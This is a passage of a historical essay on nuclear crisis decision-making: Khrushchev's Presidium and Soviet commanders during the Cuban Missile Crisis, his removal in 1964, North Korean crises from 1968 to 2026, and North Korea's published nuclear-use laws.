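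The Lunas and the bombs were late additions. On 4 September Kennedy warned publicly that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. Two days later the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed to Khrushchev that they send the island more tactical nuclear weapons. On 7 September Khrushchev approved the Lunas and the bombs but turned down 18 larger R-11 missiles. The first warheads would not reach Cuba for another four weeks, so he could have cancelled the operation without admitting it had existed. Instead he made an invasion more dangerous, and he hid from the Americans the weapons that might have deterred them.

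On 8 September Malinovsky and his chief of staff, Zakharov, told the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, that the Soviet government would decide whether his forces went into combat (*Memorandum* to the Commander of the Group of Soviet Forces, 1962). The same day the general staff drafted another order, which would have let Pliev use tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he could not reach Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. Giving permission of this kind in advance, for stated conditions, is called pre-delegation.

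Historians still argue about what Pliev thought he was allowed to do. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, astonished an American delegation in Havana in 1992 by disclosing that the tactical weapons had been in Cuba. He said Malinovsky had given commanders the permission orally before they left, and other veterans agreed. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet troops would very likely have fired the tactical weapons as soon as the Americans landed.

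The written record suggests that the commanders in Cuba did not have permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. Malinovsky left the draft order unsigned, the troops stored the warheads apart from the launchers, and Moscow forbade their use several times in October. But the commanders needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles, not the tactical weapons. Only their obedience kept them from using the tactical weapons, and some of them remembered having permission. If American marines had landed and cut Pliev's communications, his forces might have used the weapons even without a signed order.

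### The night of 22 October

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Moscow did not find out until 22 October, when Soviet officials learned that Kennedy would soon make an important announcement. At about seven that evening, Presidium members received telephone calls summoning them to the Kremlin (Fursenko, 2006, *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*). The meeting began at ten, four hours before Kennedy went on the air, and they had to guess what he would say.

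Malin's notes are in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962). Malinovsky thought the speech was probably "a pre-election stunt", and that the Americans would need at least another day to prepare an invasion. Khrushchev was more worried. He said the Soviet Union had only wanted to intimidate and restrain the United States over Cuba. "The tragic thing" was that the Americans could attack, Soviet forces would respond, and a large-scale war could follow. He also regretted not publishing the treaty with Castro.

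Khrushchev then went through his options. He could announce the treaty by radio. He could claim that all the weapons belonged to the Cubans and let them threaten to retaliate, which would have made Castro look like the owner of nuclear missiles. Or, if the Americans attacked, Soviet forces could hold back the strategic missiles and use the tactical ones. Malin wrote down the outline of an order along those lines to Pliev, whose troops should come to combat readiness and at first use no nuclear weapons. If American airborne forces landed, the troops could use tactical nuclear weapons, but not the long-range missiles without further orders.

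Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, because otherwise the Americans might have grounds to use nuclear weapons themselves. At about that time the American government sent over the text of Kennedy's speech, which announced a naval blockade (he called it a quarantine) rather than an invasion. Moscow ordered Pliev to prepare to use Soviet and Cuban troops to repel a landing, but explicitly excluded the missile division and all nuclear warheads.

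In a few hours the Soviet leaders had gone from discussing a nuclear reply to ruling one out for the time being. It's hard to say who persuaded whom. Fursenko credits Mikoyan, who in his account calmed Khrushchev, discredited Malinovsky and was almost alone in urging restraint. Malin lists Mikoyan among the speakers but records nothing he said, and the one cautious remark he does record is Malinovsky's. Fursenko also used recollections that Mikoyan dictated a few months later, which are more detailed but naturally show Mikoyan in a good light.

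The arrival of the text may have influenced the decision more than either man did. The Presidium dropped the tactical nuclear option after learning that no invasion was coming, so its restraint that night shows little about what it would have done if American paratroopers had been on their way.

When the members reconvened at ten the next morning, they ordered most of the ships still on their way to turn back. The *Aleksandrovsk*, which carried the R-14 warheads and 44 of the warheads for cruise missiles, was close to Cuba and went on to the nearest port. The members also agreed to let four submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes "move ahead". Khrushchev thus avoided a confrontation between his freighters and American warships, but still sent the submarines towards those warships.

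### Public threats and private terms

On 24 October Khrushchev told William Knox, an American businessman in Moscow, that if the Americans attacked Cuba, Guantanamo would disappear on the first day. He said he was not interested in destroying the world, but "if you want us to all meet in Hell, it's up to you". He also sent Kennedy a message threatening to ignore the blockade. The historian Peter Kornbluh points out that by then the Soviet ships nearest the blockade line were already hundreds of miles from it and heading home on Khrushchev's orders.

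The notes of the Presidium's meetings show that Khrushchev had begun to retreat the day before and was now bluffing to get better terms, as he had over Berlin. This day would seem his most defiant if we had only his letters and conversations.

Malin and another official, Aleksei Serov, both took notes when the Presidium met on 25 October. In Serov's version, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), Khrushchev says that the Soviet Union may have to dismantle the missiles in return for an American promise not to attack Cuba. He insists twice that this would not be capitulation or cowardice, "because if we fire, they will also fire". He adds that Soviet missiles can hit the United States from home and that the future depends on the Soviet Union, not on Cuba. All the members supported him, as they had when he proposed sending the missiles.

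Khrushchev also joked that Kennedy had been sleeping with a wooden knife. When Mikoyan asked why it was wooden, Khrushchev explained that a man on his first bear hunt takes one to clean out his trousers. Serov wrote the joke down, and somebody crossed it out.

The two sets of notes also differ on more important points. In Serov's, Khrushchev considers removing only the R-12s and leaving the other missiles in Cuba, an option Malin's do not mention. In Malin's, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), Khrushchev offers to let United Nations inspectors check the dismantling, but Serov's leave this out. Both men were trained officials taking notes on the same proposal in the same room, yet each left out something that Kennedy would have badly wanted to know. For most Presidium meetings, historians have only one set of notes, usually Malin's, so the lack of a recorded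 objection is weak evidence that nobody objected.

Neither man lists Malinovsky as present on 25 October, but he carried out the decision the same day. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses code names for him and Pliev, he told Pliev that two missile regiments would not be coming and to send the R-14 warheads back to the Soviet Union on the *Aleksandrovsk*. The crew were to sink the ship in an extreme situation. Soviet troops kept unloading tactical warheads from the ship on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, because Moscow still meant to leave those in Cuba.

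On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter that hinted at the bargain. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that the two of them were pulling from both ends, and warned that if they kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for either of them to untie.

### The events of 27 October

The next day Khrushchev was more confident, and he raised his demands. The Americans had not attacked, and he told the Presidium that he did not think they would, although nobody could guarantee it. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he says that if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious". He dictated a new letter asking Kennedy to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but left out the demand about Pakistan. Moscow broadcast the letter at five in the afternoon.

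Khrushchev said that they could assess later whether sending the missiles had been a mistake, and that he did not want to be obstinate. He may have been answering someone else's question or his own.

Half an hour before the broadcast, Malinovsky cabled Pliev that he "categorically" confirmed the ban on using nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The ban covered missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that Moscow feared the commanders believed they had permission. It could equally have been a routine reminder of the ban of 22 October. Malinovsky sent Pliev contradictory orders in another cable that day, telling him to stop all work on the missile sites because he was "aggravating the United Nations", and then to camouflage everything and work only at night.

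That evening, Moscow time, a Soviet anti-aircraft unit in Cuba shot down a U-2 without orders from Moscow, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two of Pliev's deputies had given the order after failing to reach him, because they feared the plane would take photographs of their positions home before an American attack. The ban on nuclear weapons did not cover ordinary anti-aircraft missiles. The next day Malinovsky told them only that they had been hasty.

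Hours later American destroyers trapped the submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been in the tropics for weeks in a boat built for northern waters, with failing equipment and no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, compared the explosions to sitting in an iron barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Orlov's account, in which Captain Valentin Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and that they would hit the Americans with everything they had.

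In Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him down. B-59 then surfaced. Another officer, Anatoly Leonenko, also remembered an order to prepare to fire, but both men were recalling events decades later, and submariners disagreed about what their instructions on the torpedoes had been. Savitsky may have been venting his anger rather than giving an order he meant. But he could fire his nuclear torpedo without a code from Moscow. Malinovsky's careful list on the same day did not mention torpedoes, and it went to Pliev, who did not command the submarines.

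Castro also added to the danger. On the night of 26 October he went to the Soviet embassy and wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack was almost certain within three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he argued, the Soviet Union must not give them a chance to launch nuclear weapons first, and should eliminate the danger for good, however harsh and terrible that was. Temple University lists the letter as urging an attack on the United States if Cuba was invaded. The ambassador passed it to the Soviet leadership. Soviet forces near Guantanamo had just moved nuclear cruise missiles within range of the American base there.

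That day Khrushchev could turn ships around, set the terms of a settlement and keep the long-range missiles from firing, since the troops in Cuba reportedly could not launch them without codes from Moscow. But he did not control the air defences closely enough to stop them from killing an American, and he could not reach B-59 or tell Castro what to do. He could forbid the use of the tactical weapons but could not physically prevent it. He had created all of these dangers by sending the weapons, and the Americans added one of their own when another U-2 strayed over Siberia by mistake the same day.

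### Why he withdrew the missiles

On 28 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that he had ordered a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked, and that the Soviet Union would agree to dismantle the missiles. He dictated a reply to Kennedy, which Radio Moscow broadcast at 5 p.m.

Fear of an imminent attack surely hurried Khrushchev. The evening before, Kennedy's brother Robert had told Dobrynin that the American military was demanding permission to return fire. Dobrynin reported in his *Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) that Robert also said the government would have to return fire if more planes were shot at. Robert offered to remove the Jupiters from Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept this secret. If Dobrynin's cable exaggerated how close Kennedy was to losing control of his generals, as Judt thinks it may have, the exaggeration was useful.

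Khrushchev may not have known about the Turkish offer when he gave in. *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Dobrynin's message only in a continuation of the meeting, after Khrushchev had agreed to dismantle the missiles and dictated his letter. If Malin's notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev was ready to settle for the promise not to invade Cuba, and the Turkish offer was an extra concession. But Malin numbered the items I, V, II, III and IX, so their order may prove very little. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky also remembered reading Dobrynin's message to the meeting before the decision.

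Khrushchev wanted a way out before 27 October, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and American ships cornered the submarine B-59. He had turned ships around on the 23rd and proposed dismantling the missiles on the 25th. His stated reason was that if the Soviet Union fired, the Americans would fire back, and he knew how many more weapons they had. The frightening events of the 27th explain why he stopped bargaining and why he announced his answer on the radio instead of waiting for diplomats to encode it.

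In his reply to Castro on 30 October, Khrushchev wrote that Castro had proposed a first nuclear strike on the enemy's territory, and that this would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned. He said he understood Castro's motive but called the proposal incorrect, adding that communists were not fighting imperialism in order to die.

Castro answered the next day that he had not asked for an attack out of the blue, only for one after the Americans had invaded. His letter supports this, but the distinction would have made little difference to people in the cities that were hit. Khrushchev had told him that no political victory would make a nuclear war worthwhile, which was unusually direct for one communist leader writing to another. Mao had argued nearly the opposite in front of Khrushchev in Moscow five years before. Khrushchev had reason to make the alternative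 sound as bad as possible, because he was justifying a retreat to a furious ally whom he had not consulted, but his letter agrees with what he had told his colleagues in private.

### The warheads nobody had noticed

The crisis continued for the Soviet leadership after 28 October, because the tactical warheads were still in Cuba and Kennedy did not know about them. Early in November Malinovsky told Pliev that the warheads would probably stay. On 8 November Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to calm Castro, suggested gradually handing all the remaining Soviet weapons over to the Cubans once they had been trained, and Moscow approved.

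Castro changed Mikoyan's mind. He ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes, and wrote to his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that the Soviet Union could not control Castro. On 22 November he asked the Presidium to let him tell Castro that a secret Soviet law banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. He had most likely made up the law. The Presidium agreed the same morning, and Mikoyan spent over four hours that evening refusing Castro's pleas to hide the warheads in caves. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

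Although Mikoyan had been right in May and is usually portrayed as sensible in accounts of the crisis, he later proposed a plan that could have made Cuba a nuclear power. Two weeks after proposing it, he stopped that from happening. He corrected himself because he was in Cuba, talking to Castro for days, while Khrushchev was relying on telegrams.

### October 1964

Two years later Khrushchev's colleagues called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea and removed him from office. They had prepared a long indictment of his domestic and foreign policy, usually attributed to the Presidium member Dmitry Polyansky. It accused him of coming very close to a big war over Suez in 1956 for the sake of Egypt, with which the Soviet Union did not even have a defence treaty. It also said that he had issued an ultimatum over Berlin that failed to frighten the Americans, then retreated at the cost of Soviet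 prestige. According to the indictment, he had taken the world to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba, become frightened himself, and accepted every American demand, including humiliating inspections of Soviet ships.

These charges are serious and mostly fair, but the one about Cuba leaves out the American promise not to invade and the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey by April 1963. Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, raised the same three crises when the Presidium confronted Khrushchev on 13 October. But nobody read the indictment to the Central Committee the next day. Instead, Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, gave a milder speech, mostly about Khrushchev's behaviour and domestic mistakes.

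Khrushchev had given his colleagues plenty of domestic reasons to remove him. After the bad harvest of 1963 he had to buy grain from the West. He had split the party's regional organisations into separate branches for industry and agriculture, which halved many officials' power, and he kept reorganising ministries. He insulted people in meetings, promoted his son-in-law and hinted that he would soon bring in younger men. These actions affected the careers of the people who voted against him. If Cuba had been their main grievance, it would be strange for them to have waited two years.

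Suslov's silence on Cuba doesn't prove that the crisis played no part in Khrushchev's removal, since the new leadership had no wish to discuss a Soviet humiliation before hundreds of people. The nuclear crises probably helped convince senior leaders that Khrushchev was dangerous, and gave them a more respectable argument for removing him than resentment. They seem unlikely to have removed him over the crises alone.

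The threat of removal did little to hold Khrushchev back beforehand. He knew the Presidium could turn on him, because it had tried in 1957, and he still proposed the missiles. If anything, he wanted a success partly because he was losing support, which fits Goemans's argument. In May the other members delayed him by three days and made his plan conditional on Castro's agreement. Some of them may have steadied him on the night of 22 October, but on the 25th and 27th they endorsed the decision to back down that he had already made.

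Khrushchev's colleagues punished him only after the danger had passed, and for a plan they had all approved. Polyansky himself spoke at the meeting on 24 May 1962, when the vote was unanimous.

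## North Korea's crises as seen from outside, 1968–2026

North Korea has never opened its archives, so nobody can check the Kims' public claims against their private discussions, as historians can for Khrushchev. The evidence consists of North Korea's actions, its state media, the recollections of defectors and foreign negotiators, and the records of its former communist allies. The allies' records are the best source on Kim Il Sung. The Wilson Center's *21 Newly Translated Soviet Documents on North Korea, 1968-1969* covers two crises with the United States, quarrels with China and the growing cult of Kim.

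An ambassador's report records what North Korean officials wanted his government to believe, and they told the Soviets very little. In 1968 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that they had given him no information about their talks with the United States. The Americans gave the transcripts to the Soviet ambassador in Washington instead. The most useful diplomatic files also date from long before North Korea had a bomb. Outsiders mostly have to infer Kim Jong Un's reasoning from missile launches and speeches.

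### Kim Il Sung and the Pueblo

On 1 November 1962, days after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, Kim Il Sung told the Soviet ambassador that this had been "the sole correct decision". Two weeks later he asked for free weapons, including enough anti-aircraft missiles to raise his air-defence regiments from 2 to 14. Radchenko's *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo* draws on records of both conversations from Russian archives. Khrushchev reportedly refused, and Kim sided with China until Khrushchev fell. Kim's praise for the withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that he was cautious himself.

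In January 1968 about thirty North Korean commandos tried and failed to kill the South Korean president, Park Chung Hee, at his residence in Seoul. On 23 January North Korean forces captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, off their east coast, killing one sailor and taking 82 prisoner.

The United States sent more ships and planned to bomb the North with F-4 fighters, but then shelved the plan, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *New NKIDP report* (2011). *An Unusual Role*, a study of Soviet diplomacy during the crisis, finds that Washington thought force would be futile and might lead to unpredictable escalation. President Johnson also wanted the crew back alive, and the United States was already fighting in Vietnam.

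On 31 January Kim wrote to the Soviet premier that he counted on Soviet help under their 1961 treaty if the Americans attacked. The Soviets had learned of the seizure from the press. They asked Kim to come to Moscow, but he said he was too busy and sent his defence minister. On 26 February Brezhnev told the minister that the treaty was defensive. Within days Kim assured the Soviet ambassador that he was against "military hysteria", and officials slowed the evacuation of North Korean cities.

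Brezhnev took the credit for this, but he had not changed Kim's behaviour much. In Romanian files published by the Wilson Center, a Soviet official laments that when Moscow urged moderation, "our position is not taken into account". Kim kept the crew until December, when an American general signed a confession that his government immediately disowned. The North Korean foreign minister, Pak Seong-cheol, had predicted that the Americans would sign, because if they went to war they would get back only corpses.

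Radchenko has interpreted Kim in two somewhat different ways. In his study of the Russian files, he argues that Kim most likely never meant to fight and wanted tension in order to mobilise his people and get more Soviet aid. He compares this with Mao's shelling of Jinmen in 1958. In a later essay, *We will fight them to the last man*, Radchenko argues that Kim was not bluffing, and believed he could avoid a suicidal war only by appearing ready for one. Both interpretations can be true if Kim had no plan to start a war but would have fought back. Nobody found out whether he would, because the Americans did not attack.

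### The spy plane and the poplar tree

On 15 April 1969, Kim Il Sung's birthday, a North Korean fighter shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. *Lessons from Four North Korean Shootdown Attempts, 1959–81* (Mobley 2019) puts the plane about 80 nautical miles from the coast, while the Wilson Center's *The EC-121 Shoot Down and North Korea's Coercive Theory of Victory* puts it at 40 miles. Both distances are well outside North Korean airspace. North Korea had moved two of its best fighters to a nearby training base on 28 March, and American analysts had assumed the move was for training.

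The Soviet ambassador met Pak the next evening and asked whether the Koreans expected an American strike. According to *Record of a Conversation with Pak Seong-cheol* (Sudarikov, 1969), Pak replied that the pilots had not been thinking about what would happen next, and added, "We also have not been thinking about it." Someone wrote "?!" beside this in the margin of the Soviet file.

Pak argued that if North Korea did nothing about one intruding plane, two would come the next day, then four or five, and the danger of war would grow. A firm rebuff would reduce it. The Wilson Center essay interprets this as a coherent strategy of using small attacks to prevent a large one. But an enemy who reasoned the same way would also respond with a firm rebuff, and Pak agreed that an exchange of strikes would mean war. Towards the end of the meeting, he asked the ambassador whether he thought the Americans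 would fight.

The Americans prepared to retaliate for the shootdown of the EC-121. A former air force lieutenant recalls in Asia Times that he helped plan an air attack that never took place. By June the Pentagon also had contingency plans for using nuclear weapons against North Korea. President Nixon stopped the reconnaissance flights, then resumed them three days later with fighter escorts, according to Station HYPO's *Remembering the Crew of EC-121 Beggar Shadow* (2026). He later feared that the communists had probed with bayonets and found "mush", a remark quoted in DMZ War's *EC-121 Shootdown*. Pak and his colleagues had inferred from the Pueblo crisis that the Americans would not retaliate, and Nixon's restraint confirmed that inference.

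The United States responded much more forcefully in 1976. On 18 August, American and South Korean soldiers went to trim a poplar in the jointly guarded area at Panmunjom, on the border, and North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes and clubs. Both Koreas went on alert. On 21 August, the Americans cut the tree down, with troops standing by and B-52 bombers in the air. DeLateur's *Murder at Panmunjom* studies this operation as successful crisis control. Popa (1976), writing from the Romanian embassy in Pyongyang on 21 August, saw too little evidence to expect a large war.

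North Korean troops did not interfere, and Kim sent a message of regret within hours. In October he gave his own version to Hoffmann, the East German defence minister. Hoffmann's *Report on a Stay of a GDR Military Delegation in the DPRK* (1976) records Kim saying that an American had thrown the first axe, and that President Ford had staged the incident to win re-election. Kim stressed that he had expressed regret but conceded nothing on reparations. He also admitted that keeping workers on guard for 14 days had slightly hurt production. Hoffmann thought Kim wanted to convince East Germany, and through it the Soviets, that he would not start a war.

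Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim ordered the killings. If he did not, angry soldiers whom he had trained to hate Americans started the crisis, and he could control only how it ended.

### The reactor crisis of 1993–94

By the early 1990s, Kim was losing his allies. The Soviet Union had collapsed and China had turned to market reforms. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, the American victory over Iraq in 1991 also showed how outdated North Korea's Soviet-designed weapons were. Food was so short that the press told people to eat only two meals a day.

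In March 1993, after international inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it began unloading the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. It warned that it would treat United Nations sanctions as an act of war. One of its negotiators had already told a South Korean counterpart that Seoul would become a sea of fire.

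President Clinton's government prepared sanctions and a plan to bomb Yongbyon. On 16 June officials were at the White House discussing reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say Kim had agreed to freeze the programme. Kim died three weeks later, and in October his son's government signed an agreement to stop making plutonium in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

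This was probably the closest the two countries came to war after 1969. The reinforcements were themselves dangerous, because North Korean generals had watched the Americans build up forces for months before attacking Iraq, and so had reason to attack first. Kim had invited Carter years earlier, so he may have been keeping a way to back down, but he could not have known that Carter would arrive before the reinforcements.

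### Kim Jong Il's bomb and the attacks of 2010

Kim Jong Il conducted North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. It largely failed, yielding less than a kiloton. That July, a long-range missile had blown up about forty seconds into its flight. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but there was little danger of war, and by February 2007 North Korea and the United States had reached a new agreement. Daily NK's *Kim Jong Il Must Feel His "Life Threatened" to Surrender Nukes* (2006) reported a view that the North was unlikely to launch a major attack, but would use the bomb to support "indirect aggression" against the South.

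The events of 2010 partly support this. On 26 March an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, killing 46 sailors. An international team led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. On 23 November North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong after a South Korean firing exercise in disputed waters, killing four people, two of them civilians.

South Korea fired back and considered air strikes. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that the United States had talked South Korea out of a disproportionate response. In December South Korea held another firing exercise on the island. North Korea had threatened to hit back harder than before, but on the day it announced that the exercise was not worth a response. North Korea had attacked twice in a year, and the United States had helped to restrain South Korea both times.

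### The promise to "destroy the earth"

In a popular story, Kim Jong Il promises to destroy the earth if North Korea loses a war. In the usual version, Kim Il Sung asks his generals what they would do after a defeat, and only his son has an answer. The story was in print by 2006, when Gordon Chang, an American lawyer and commentator, published *Nuclear Showdown*. Its foreword, dated September 2005, opens with "If we lose, I will destroy the world". Chang does not state when Kim Jong Il said this, to whom, or who reported it.

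Chang's book is incautious, and The Japan Times headlined its 2006 review *Sticking to the invective is less effective*. But in his January 2007 foreword to the paperback, Chang judges Kim unlikely to start hostilities "unless he feels he is in extreme jeopardy".

The quotation is too weak to use as evidence of Kim's intentions. The story may have begun as propaganda, since the scene with the generals makes him look like a worthy heir, though no known record confirms this. Even if he said it, he was talking about what he would do after losing, and a weak state has good reason to make such threats in advance. He also could not have carried out the threat, because he had fewer than ten bombs and no reliable long-range missile.

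### Kim Jong Un and Trump

The crisis of 2017 was the first in which North Korea could plausibly threaten American cities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 and 28 July | North Korea tests its first two intercontinental missiles |
| 8 August | President Trump threatens "fire and fury" |
| 10 August | North Korea publishes a plan to fire four missiles into the sea 30 to 40 km from Guam, an American island with a bomber base |
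| 14 August | Kim reviews the plan and decides to watch the Americans a little longer |
| 29 August | North Korea fires a missile over Japan |
| 3 September | It carries out its sixth and largest nuclear test |
| 15 September | It fires another missile over Japan, which flies about 3,700 km, far enough to reach Guam |
| 19–22 September | Trump threatens to "totally destroy" North Korea; Kim calls him a "dotard", and his foreign minister suggests testing a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific |
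| 23 September | American bombers fly along North Korea's east coast |
| 29 November | North Korea tests a missile that could reach the whole American mainland, and Kim declares his nuclear force complete |

The Guam plan specified a flight time of 1,065 seconds but left the decision to launch to Kim. He could therefore suspend it without appearing to give in, and Trump praised him for doing so. Kim then demonstrated the same type of missile by firing it in another direction, over Japan. This looks like careful brinkmanship, though a failure in flight could have killed people there.

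After the bomber flight, North Korea's foreign minister claimed a right to shoot down American bombers even outside the country's airspace. Kim's grandfather had shot down an American plane, the EC-121, outside that airspace, but Kim did not try to do the same. He may have been more careful, or his forces may have been less capable, since South Korean intelligence suspected that their radar had missed the bombers.

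Kim started to end the crisis on 1 January 2018, when he offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. He suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April and met Trump in Singapore in June, where they signed a vague statement about denuclearisation. In February 2019, Kim travelled for more than two days by train to Hanoi, where he offered to close Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its most damaging sanctions. Trump refused, and Kim went home without an agreement. They met again at Panmunjom in June, but talks between their officials failed in October.

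After this public failure, Kim did not start another crisis like that of 2017. He resumed testing with short-range missiles, which Trump said did not bother him, and did not test intercontinental ones again until 2022.

### What Pyongyang learned from Venezuela and Iran

American forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and went to war with Iran soon afterwards. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also fell. These events made a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a leader or cut him off from his armed forces, a more immediate danger for Kim.

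The day after Maduro's capture, North Korea launched hypersonic missiles that flew about 1,000 km, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kim Jong Un Tests Hypersonic Missiles After US Seizes Maduro* (2026). Kim said that "the recent geopolitical crisis" showed why he needed a more advanced deterrent. 38 North's *North Korea's Initial Reaction to US Operations in Venezuela* (2026) points out that he may not have meant Venezuela. The launch came only hours after the first news reports, so his forces had very likely prepared it beforehand.

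The foreign ministry condemned the "rogue and brutal nature of the U.S.", stronger language than it had used about the bombing of Iran, but did not describe what the Americans had done. The main domestic newspapers did not report the operation for at least the first few days. Kim may not have wanted his people to learn how easily foreign soldiers could carry off a president.

Kim Jong Un was more open about the war in Iran. In a speech to the Supreme People's Assembly in March, he said the situation "clearly proves" that North Korea had been right to reject American "sweet talk" about disarming, though CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision* notes that he did not name Iran. Experts in The Star's *Is North Korean leader Kim Jong Un rattled* (2026) thought such events might strengthen his belief in nuclear weapons rather than push him into talks. A month before the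 speech, he had told a party congress that he was ready for peace or war, but would talk to Washington only if it recognised North Korea as a nuclear state (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*).

There is little sign that the events of 2026 changed Kim's mind, though they gave him better examples for a conclusion he had already reached. North Korea had been making the same argument for years. In March 2011, when Western aircraft were bombing Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had used "sweet words" to disarm Libya before attacking it.

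He also kept some limits. By spring 2026 North Korea had not tested a nuclear device since 2017. Kelsey Davenport, an arms control expert, told DW that another test would make it harder for Russia and China to shield the country at the United Nations. North Korea did keep testing missiles. *North Korea claims first test of smaller cluster warheads on cruise missiles* (Zwirko, 2026) describes a launch on 2 November. Two days later, during American and South Korean air drills, the country held its fourth weapons test in a week, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says test-fired new air defense missile system, long-range cruise missile* (2026). None of these tests came close to causing a crisis like the one in 2017.

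### Strategy, risk or politics at home

One explanation for this record is that the Kims calculate that provoking stronger enemies helps them survive. If so, they should attack when the other side would find it hard to retaliate, and stop when retaliation becomes likely. Their behavior mostly fits this pattern. Kim Il Sung seized the Pueblo while the Vietnam War was occupying American forces, and expressed regret in 1976 once American bombers were in the air. After North Korea fired at an American SR-71 spy plane in 1981, President Reagan sent the plane back along the same route with aircraft ready to strike the launch site within a minute, and the North apparently did not fire again.

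Another explanation is that North Korea's leaders tolerate more risk than other leaders. The best evidence is the attack on the EC-121. Shooting down the plane gained North Korea little, the new American president was hard to predict, and Pak said nobody had considered how the president might respond. Pak may have been feigning indifference to impress the ambassador, but if he was telling the truth, North Korea planned the attack carefully without giving much thought to its consequences.

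The third explanation is domestic politics. American officials suspected in 1969 that the shootdown was partly a birthday present for Kim Il Sung, and the attacks of 2010 came as Kim Jong Il was preparing his son to succeed him. He made Kim Jong Un a general in September, two months before the shelling of Yeonpyeong. But North Korea denied sinking the Cheonan, and a leader who wants to impress the public would be expected to claim his victories. The denial fits better if Kim Jong Il wanted to impress his generals, who would have known the truth. Kim Il Sung's complaint about lost production in 1976 suggests that war scares were not always useful at home.

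The episodes of 1969, 1976 and August 2017 best distinguish between these explanations. A leader who simply liked risk would have been less likely to apologise in the 1976 dispute over a tree or to suspend the Guam plan in 2017, and one who calculated well would have considered Nixon's response before killing 31 Americans in 1969. Domestic politics probably affected when the Kims provoked a crisis more than how they ended it. The record as a whole suggests that the Kims calculated, but often relied on thin evidence about their enemies and accepted dangers that a better-informed leader might have refused.

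The record of these crises may also make the Kims look more skilful than they were. If any of the crises had ended in a major war, the regime would probably not have survived to face another, so we would see a long series of narrow escapes whether the Kims were skilful or lucky. Several of the crises ended because the United States and South Korea held back, and the Kims could not be sure that they would.

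Starting the series in 1968 also leaves out Kim Il Sung's misjudgment in 1950, when he assured Stalin that he could conquer the South in days, before the Americans had time to intervene. The Americans intervened almost at once. By October Stalin was telling him to evacuate what remained of his army, and Kim survived because Mao sent Chinese troops.

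## North Korea's nuclear laws and launch arrangements

North Korea has published rules about who may use its nuclear weapons and when. It adopted one law in 2013 and another in September 2022, then amended its constitution in March 2026. These texts are the closest thing outsiders have to the secret orders that Malinovsky sent for Pliev to follow in Cuba, but Kim Jong Un published them at least partly so that his enemies would read them.

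### Two laws and a constitution

| | 2013 law | September 2022 law | Article 89 of the 2026 constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order use | The Supreme Commander of the Korean People's Army | The president of State Affairs, who has "all decisive powers" | The chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who "may" delegate this authority |
| When | To retaliate or to repel an invasion | Five cases, some of them before any attack | No conditions |
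| If an attack endangers command | No provision | A strike "automatically and immediately" | No provision beyond the power to delegate |

Kim holds all of these titles. The switch from a military title to a civilian one probably meant little, because under Article 89 he commands the nuclear forces as both chairman and supreme commander. In 2022 some analysts still thought the switch mattered. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, argued in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that political considerations would now count alongside military ones. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a study of how North Korea could control its weapons, suggested that the change might reflect trouble between Kim and the army.

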